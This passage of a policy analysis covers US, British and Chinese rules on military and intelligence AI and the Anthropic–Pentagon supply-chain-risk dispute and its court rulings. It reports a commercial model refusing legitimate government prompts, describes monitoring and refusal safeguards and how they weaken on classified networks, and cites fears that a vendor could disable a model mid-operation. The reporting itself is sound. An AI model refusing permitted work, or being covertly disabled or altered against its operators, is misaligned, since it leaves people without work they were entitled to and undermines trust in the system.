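| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Only officials whom the statute names | Committees of Congress, where the statute requires a report |
| Presidential memorandum | The president, at any time | The president, or agency heads where the memorandum allows it | The agency and the White House |
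| Department directive | The defence secretary or deputy secretary | Officials whom the directive names | The chain of command and the department's lawyers |
| Review by Congress | Congress | The president can limit notice of some covert actions to eight congressional leaders | Members and staff with clearance |
| Inspectors general | Congress sets their powers, and the president can remove them | The defence secretary can stop a Pentagon inquiry on security grounds but must tell Congress | The agency's head and Congress, and the public if the findings are unclassified |
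| Courts | Congress sets much of their jurisdiction | The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret | The parties, and the public unless the judge seals the case |

Most of the relevant statutes are older than modern AI and regulate activities regardless of the software used. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, for example, generally requires a court order before an agency wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. It does little to restrict buying commercial data, and intelligence agencies have bought data about Americans, including phone location records, without a warrant. Searching such records used to take analysts a lot of time, and language models make it much faster. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that AI can infer people's relationships, movements and political views, and can also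 wrongly mark people as threats, particularly when it processes languages other than English. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance does not prevent any of this if the purchase and the search were both legal.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. An accompanying public framework divided agencies' uses of AI by risk. It prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from the decisions that lead to a nuclear launch. It allowed "high-impact" uses, such as identifying someone by biometrics alone for military action, only if agencies first assessed the risks, tested the system and put trained people in charge of it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions in writing if they would seriously impede a critical operation.

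The framework was not especially strict. Several of its prohibitions repeated existing law, and the agencies applied it to themselves. But it gave uneasy analysts and lawyers a specific list to cite, and Congress something to ask about.

President Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cancels NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The new memorandum forbids the national-security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations at every level of command. AI systems must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

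NSPM-11 does not list high-risk uses or require any steps before an agency starts using a system, though other documents may restore some of this. It gave the White House budget office and an interagency committee 90 days, until September 3, to write a policy for AI in national security systems. That policy should resemble the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". Because the old framework ended immediately, agencies may have had only their own internal policies to follow over the summer.

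The memorandum also promised a classified annex within the same 90 days, "to address sensitive national security issues". Biden's memorandum had one too, with good reason, since a rule about a particular method of collection could reveal the method. But outsiders cannot tell whether an annex tightens the public text or makes exceptions to it, and even Congress may struggle to get access to a secret presidential order. Trump signed one on offensive cyber operations in 2018, and the White House let senior lawmakers read it only after they had put a demand for it in the defence act for 2020.

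Under its last clause, NSPM-11 creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. If an agency breaks the memorandum and harms someone, the victim cannot sue over the breach, only over a violation of the Constitution or a statute. This leaves enforcement of the memorandum to the president and the officials the president appoints. Nearly all presidential memorandums contain this clause, including Biden's, so it isn't evidence that Trump weakened anyone's legal position.

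The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, gave the harshest reading of NSPM-11. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights "lip service" because agencies get so little instruction on how to protect them. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects many noncitizens as well. The complaint about missing instructions is hard to answer, but the one about citizens is weaker because a memorandum cannot narrow the Constitution or a statute. Still, staff who read only the memorandum might misunderstand whom the law protects.

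Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz take a more favourable view of NSPM-11 in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. In practice, Nguyen argues, this means agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomous weapons policy, sees "more continuity than change", because experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain accountable for military AI. Horowitz adds that whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy is a separate question. Partly for that reason, Horowitz wants Congress to closely monitor how the agencies use AI. Nguyen goes further and wants Congress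 to write the limits into law.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as one from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The principle of responsibility has survived, as Horowitz says, but most of the procedure has gone, at least in public. The procedure probably mattered more, because a mandatory test can catch a fault before anyone is hurt, while a commander can be held responsible only afterwards, and only if somebody finds out what happened.

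### Directive 3000.09, from the laboratory to the battlefield

The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023, adding a working group on autonomous weapons (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

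The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, explains that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but need not control it by hand (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). An officer could study an area, decide that a weapon is suitable and launch it, and the weapon could then find and attack its target alone. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve every shot, although many people think it does. It also leaves undefined what level of judgment is "appropriate" for each weapon.

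Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks any air-defence radar it recognises. The directive doesn't cover laboratory research or early field experiments, Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. The first senior review comes before formal development, when the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project. They consider, among other things, whether the drone will stay within the time and area limits its commander sets, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't.

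The Army and its contractor then build the drone and test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review it again before troops can use it in operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two sign again. They now have test results, training plans and a legal review, so they can judge the weapon the contractor delivered, which may differ from the one it proposed.

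Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both senior reviews because they attack only targets that a person has selected. The exemption also covers human-supervised systems that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to approve each interception could be fatal.

If there is an "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive every review except the legal one. Nobody outside the department has to agree, and the deputy secretary reports to the secretary, who may be demanding the weapon.

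Even without a waiver, the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", in Horowitz's words. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on such weapons, called the reissued version an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. That criticism is fair if the aim is to keep a class of weapons from existing. The reviews can still stop a bad project, though probably not one that the secretary badly wants. A programme manager with a poorly tested drone needs signatures from senior people who did not build it and who would have to explain a disaster.

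The directive also covers only weapons, and much of the AI described so far isn't part of a weapon. In the Iran campaign, Maven helped staff find and rank targets, and people then ordered the strikes. Such a planning system does not need the senior reviews, no matter how many targets it proposes or how little time people have to check them. The law of war still applies to each attack, but no one has to certify beforehand that the software and its users make good decisions together.

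NSPM-11 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive needs clearer definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed on September 3, and there is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known. If the department has changed the directive without announcing it, a 2023 law requires it to brief the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and explain why.

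### What Congress wrote into the 2026 defence act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year to set defence policy and approve spending levels. Lawmakers treat it as a must-pass bill, so they attach many provisions to it, and the act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen on AI. Most of those about controlling AI require the Pentagon to produce documents or report to Congress.

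Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver under Directive 3000.09, so a weapon may have been in combat for a month before they hear of the waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues found that the department does not have to send a new notice if a waiver runs past its expected end. A drone could therefore be deployed in combat under a waiver expected to last six months and still be in use three years later without another notice. Under an earlier act, the committees also receive annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

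Section 1533, which covers AI models more generally, orders a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing them, including their performance, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) adds that the framework will apply to both development and procurement. It is due by June 2027, and the department must use it to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028. The Pentagon took only months to replace Claude in Maven, so a model could easily enter and leave service before its assessment is due.

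A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. GenAI.mil and Maven qualify, but a tool that 40 planners use to choose targets does not, nor does one that a small team uses to break into foreign networks. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the most powerful systems might well be available to very few people, and the act leaves it unclear how far the new framework will cover them. The number of users is a poor measure of danger. The Pentagon needs some cut-off, because it cannot closely examine every program that helps someone write a memo, but Congress could have added any system that helps select targets, however few people use it.

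Section 1535 requires the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must prepare a policy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), and propose ways to keep humans making the important decisions. Its report is due on January 31, 2027. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or money and required only one meeting every three months. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans, but at the end of June 2026, nothing public showed whether the department had met the April deadline.

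Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or build, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness, according to Tech Policy Press. It also requires officials to look for AI systems that one agency uses and others could adopt. Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses. These instructions are sensible, but an agency can keep a system even after recording that it is unfair.

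Congress wrote firmer provisions elsewhere in the same act. Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but allows case-by-case waivers. Section 1509 limits money for a large project to link the military services' sensors and commanders until the secretary delivers a plan for measuring its progress. No comparable provision withholds money for a frontier model until somebody has tested it.

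The reporting duties also conflict with what the department's leaders want. In his AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Hegseth treats slow adoption as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Section 1533 leaves terms such as "governance structures" undefined, and officials who have read the strategy will probably not interpret them in the most demanding way.

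### The 2027 act

In June 2026, the House and Senate armed services committees approved drafts of the next act that went further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate committee's version, which kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

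If these rules became law, a defence secretary could not cancel them with a memo. The record of how a system chose its targets would be especially useful. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could see what data the software had used and rely less on the memories of those involved.

The draft had weaknesses too. It did not mention the waiver, leaving unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the reviews aside. It did not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in several other Democratic bills. It would have given much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the moves in Congress but found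 important gaps in the protection of civilians. The draft also supported the technology, urging the department to "maximize uses" of it. The Republican majority accepted the text, most of which came from two senior Democrats.

The House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. It gave the department a year to update its policy, compared with 90 days in NSPM-11, and required procedures for identifying which humans authorise, supervise and end each use of force. By then, lawmakers in both parties had reasons to want more than promises. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

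The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the annual defence bill on December 8, 2026, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), again includes an intelligence authorisation act. Its research and testing title has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, a trial of automated data security for AI systems and the publication of the testing office's annual reports. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the June drafts' rules for autonomous weapons, so those drafts are better evidence of what each committee wanted than of what will become law. When it was released, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

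### Who would find out

These rules can be enforced only if someone learns that an agency has broken them. By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees of Congress informed of significant intelligence activities, and the armed services committees receive reports on the most secret military programmes. Few committee staff are cleared to read those reports, and members who learn something alarming usually can't tell voters or outside experts. Members can question officials in private, hold up nominations and cut funding. Cutting funding is their strongest power, because it is a crime for officials to spend money that Congress has withheld.

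The best-documented test of this arrangement is the National Security Agency's collection of phone records. From 2006, with a secret court's approval, the agency used a clause in a counter-terrorism law to collect records of a large share of the phone calls made in the United States. The congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them. In June 2013 a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the phone programme to the press. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute had never authorised it, and Congress ended it a month later.

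Congress, a court and the agency's own lawyers were all involved in the phone programme from early on, and it still ran for years until someone leaked it. Misuse of AI could be harder to notice. The phone programme needed a huge database and regular court orders, whereas an analyst with a general-purpose model already running on a classified network could begin a new kind of search by typing a paragraph. Software can log every such request, and inspectors could sample the logs, but only if the agency keeps them and hands them over.

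Inspectors general are the people most likely to check whether agencies follow the rules. They can demand documents, question staff and protect whistleblowers, and unlike someone who sues, they don't need to prove personal harm. But they are easy to remove. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on military matters, which affected the court cases between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

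Military lawyers matter even more day to day, since the legal review is the one step in Directive 3000.09 that no one can waive. In February 2025 Hegseth replaced the services' most senior lawyers and told reporters that he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks to orders. Their successors may be just as rigorous, but they saw their predecessors replaced, and their reviews will be of little use if they are afraid to object.

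The American rules work best on activities that appear in purchasing and budget records. A contracting officer will notice an invoice from DeepSeek, and a new autonomous drone that goes through ordinary procurement needs too many signatures to stay hidden from senior officials. The rules work worst when an agency finds a new use for a model it already has, when only a few people use the system, or when the department's leaders want an exception. In those cases, the main protection is the judgment of the people involved and their willingness to object.

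### Britain

British defence has a similar weakness. No statute deals specifically with military AI, and the Ministry of Defence can rewrite the rules it has set for itself. In 2022 it promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American one. In November 2024 it added a more detailed internal directive, JSP 936, which requires project teams to assess legal and ethical risks throughout a system's life and senior officers to take responsibility for them. Parliament can question ministers about these rules but does not approve individual weapons. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

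Britain's intelligence agencies face much stronger outside control, although it concerns data and surveillance more than AI. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant to intercept communications or hack a device needs approval from a minister and then from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. In urgent cases, the commissioner can decide up to three working days later. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that they were watched, the requirement that defeated the American challenge in 2013.

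In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully kept large amounts of personal data for years, and that the Home Office had failed to look into warning signs. It did not order MI5 to delete the data. Outside judges who can refuse warrants are a real constraint, but they rely on facts that the agency supplies. In this case, commissioners had kept approving warrants because MI5 had not told them about the problem.

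In 2024 Parliament let the agencies keep and examine large datasets under lighter rules if the people in them have little or no expectation of privacy, for instance because the data is already public. The agencies wanted the change partly to make it easier to train AI models. Judicial commissioners still approve the categories of data, but agency heads can authorise most individual datasets within them. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, though ministers can withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports.

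### China

The People's Liberation Army belongs to China's Communist Party and not, in the usual sense, to the state. Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Political commissars share authority with commanders in most units, party committees make the major decisions, and the commission has its own discipline inspectors, prosecutors and courts. Neither China's parliament nor any independent court or newspaper investigates the army.

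This gives China's leader more direct power over his military than an American president has. Xi could keep language models out of a particular kind of operation without negotiating with a legislature or a contractor. He may have reasons to want such limits, because the party does not fully command a weapon that makes its own decisions, a problem Chinese military writers have raised. In 2021 the government told other countries that weapons should remain under human control. But the army publishes little about how it reviews or tests AI, so outsiders have no Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09 to examine. A citizen harmed by the army's use of AI also has no realistic way to challenge it.

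The party's controls are mainly meant to keep the army loyal and punish corruption. Since 2023, investigations have brought down two former defence ministers and much of the high command, and by January 2026 they had reached most members of the Central Military Commission. Xi can evidently remove almost any officer. But several of these cases involved corruption in weapons buying that inspectors had failed to catch for years, so it is doubtful that the same inspectors would catch a badly tested targeting model.

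## Can AI companies limit what a state does with their models?

American agencies write most of the rules for their own use of AI, but for about two years a supplier, Anthropic, also prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Hegseth needed Anthropic's agreement to change those terms, which he doesn't need to rewrite a Pentagon directive. In 2026 he demanded that the company drop them, declared it a security risk when it refused, and moved the work to its competitors. Two federal courts then disagreed on whether he had acted legally.

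### What a vendor can control

An AI company can limit a government's use of its model through the contract, the model's training, and decisions about what to supply in future. Most of these controls weaken once the model runs on a classified network. Anthropic's controls are the best documented, because the company described them in sworn statements that the government mostly did not challenge. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

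A usage policy lists uses that the customer agrees to avoid. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Such terms still bind the customer on a classified network, but Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude to do, so it would learn of a breach only if an official, a contractor or a journalist revealed it. Anthropic could then sue, though the government might ask the judge to exclude the evidence as a state secret.

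Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are in the model's parameters, whichever network it runs on. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. But the government versions of Claude are "less prone to refuse" requests that civilian users could not make, according to Anthropic's complaint against the Pentagon, quoted in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*.

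Whether a model refuses also depends on the information in the request. A list of phone numbers and locations may not show whether the people on it are Americans. A request to rank vehicles in a satellite image doesn't show whether a person will check the result before a missile is launched. Training is therefore much better at keeping a model from explaining how to make a weapon than at enforcing either of Anthropic's two prohibitions.

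Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, but Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

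The commercial version of Claude has separate safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent safeguard on the government version only gave each prompt a risk score. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

Anthropic also cannot remotely alter or shut down a model on these networks. Its role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Each new version of Claude is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to replace the old one. Anthropic does control how it trains the next version and whether it supplies one. This gives it some power because models go out of date quickly, but that power takes months to have any effect.

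Developers of open-weight models have even less control, because they cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used one to build a military chatbot.

### From negotiation to blacklist

The Pentagon did not at first treat Anthropic's restrictions as a danger. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. With the restrictions in place, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it one of the four contracts worth up to $200 million.

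The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the vendor's policy forbids it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic had different reasons for keeping each restriction. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A manufacturer is well placed to judge its product's reliability, but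 whether surveillance law is strict enough is a political question.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the department's demand into policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. Anthropic could therefore no longer expect an exception without the secretary's approval.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how Anthropic's technology had contributed to the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told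 the department that the company did not object to the use of its technology in the operation. The public record does not show what the executive asked.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

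Amodei refused publicly on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He stressed how much Anthropic had done for the armed forces, including being the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

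The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on them. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have forced a cloud provider with one Pentagon contract to drop Anthropic as a customer.

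The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only where they used Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft agreement and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

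The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Iran campaign began the day after Hegseth's announcement, so American forces fought it with Claude still in Maven, although their leaders had declared it a risk. Other companies' models had replaced Claude in Maven by September, and officials expected to finish moving the remaining classified work off Claude by October.

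### Two laws and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a US finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which allows the government to exclude it from defence systems and contracts. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
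| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
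| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

The early rulings differed. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the president's and secretary's wider bans. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court supervision of military purchasing during a war. The § 4713 designation therefore stayed in force throughout the litigation, and the department kept removing Claude from its systems while Anthropic was winning in California.

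### The California ruling

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. The statute concerns an adversary who might secretly interfere with a system, and Congress passed it because of fears about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Anthropic had openly stated which uses it would not permit. In Lin's view, a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

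The government's evidence was weak. Its explanation came entirely from Michael's four-page memorandum, written after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government's lawyers stopped relying on the claim. They argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. But the department tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the lawyers offered no evidence that these tests would miss a problem. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

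That left trust as the only thing setting Anthropic apart. Lin found that the department had not acted as if it sincerely feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael had continued to negotiate. By April, officials were discussing uses for Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started to deploy it.

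The department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees contained no such explanation. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

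Lin also found two constitutional violations. First, the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Lin based this finding on complaints about the company's public statements in both Hegseth's announcement and Michael's memorandum. Second, the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. Here Lin relied on a decision from nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit itself had faulted the Pentagon for labelling the Chinese firm Hesai a "Chinese military company" without advance notice.

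Despite its victory, Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also made clear that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. However, the Pentagon could not use § 3252 to label Anthropic an adversary, or order every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company. The government's own lawyers conceded that the contractor ban had no basis in law.

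### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and Katsas read those words broadly. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The questions about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

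Anthropic's motives did not matter on this reading. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion extensively, reports that the majority was willing to assume the company had "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In response to the point about the missing off switch, the majority argued that the department needs new versions of its AI systems, each of which gives Anthropic another chance to shape what the model will do.

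The law requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to investigate every contractor's use of Claude. It also excused the lack of advance notice, reasoning that the 2018 law lets the secretary delay notice in an emergency and that any mistake had done no lasting harm because Anthropic later received the department's reasons, replied to them and lost again on June 3.

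On free speech, the majority held that the department excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it supports AI regulation. Lin had found the opposite from much the same events. The timing doesn't show which motive was the real one, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the department in the same public statement. Lin's reading seems stronger, since Michael's memorandum itself lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as something that raised the risk. Still, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its clearance, and the department acted only after the company refused the term.

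Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it means deliberate subversion and deceit, and doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly says she argued that Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk. Her comments at the May hearing are consistent with her dissent. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her saying that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and calling the designation "a spectacular overreach".

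Both rulings can legally stand. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, and the 2018 law gives that court sole authority over challenges to designations under § 4713. The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for Anthropic's military business, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work on them. The California ruling protects the rest of the company's business. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers had asked what the bans meant.

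The majority's reading would also cover many companies besides Anthropic. Every frontier developer trains its models to behave in some ways and not others, and so shapes what the next version will do for the government. If that is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the main difference between a trusted supplier and a security threat is whether the company has accepted the secretary's terms. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which warns of more uncertainty for contractors. The law professor Kevin Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggest the law was meant for other threats.

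On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and the full court rehears very few cases. The designation stays in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

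### What the other vendors accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the blacklisting, and xAI had already accepted an all-lawful-uses standard, according to news reports that month.

OpenAI said it had kept its own limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, including one on autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can change that policy. The clause therefore adds little to the rules the Pentagon already sets for itself.

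The surveillance terms were firmer. After criticism, OpenAI said the department had agreed to add a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. On paper, that is close to what Anthropic wanted, although the word "intentionally" could still allow Americans' data to turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. The agreement suggests that the department objected less to the wording of a limit than to a supplier publicly insisting on one.

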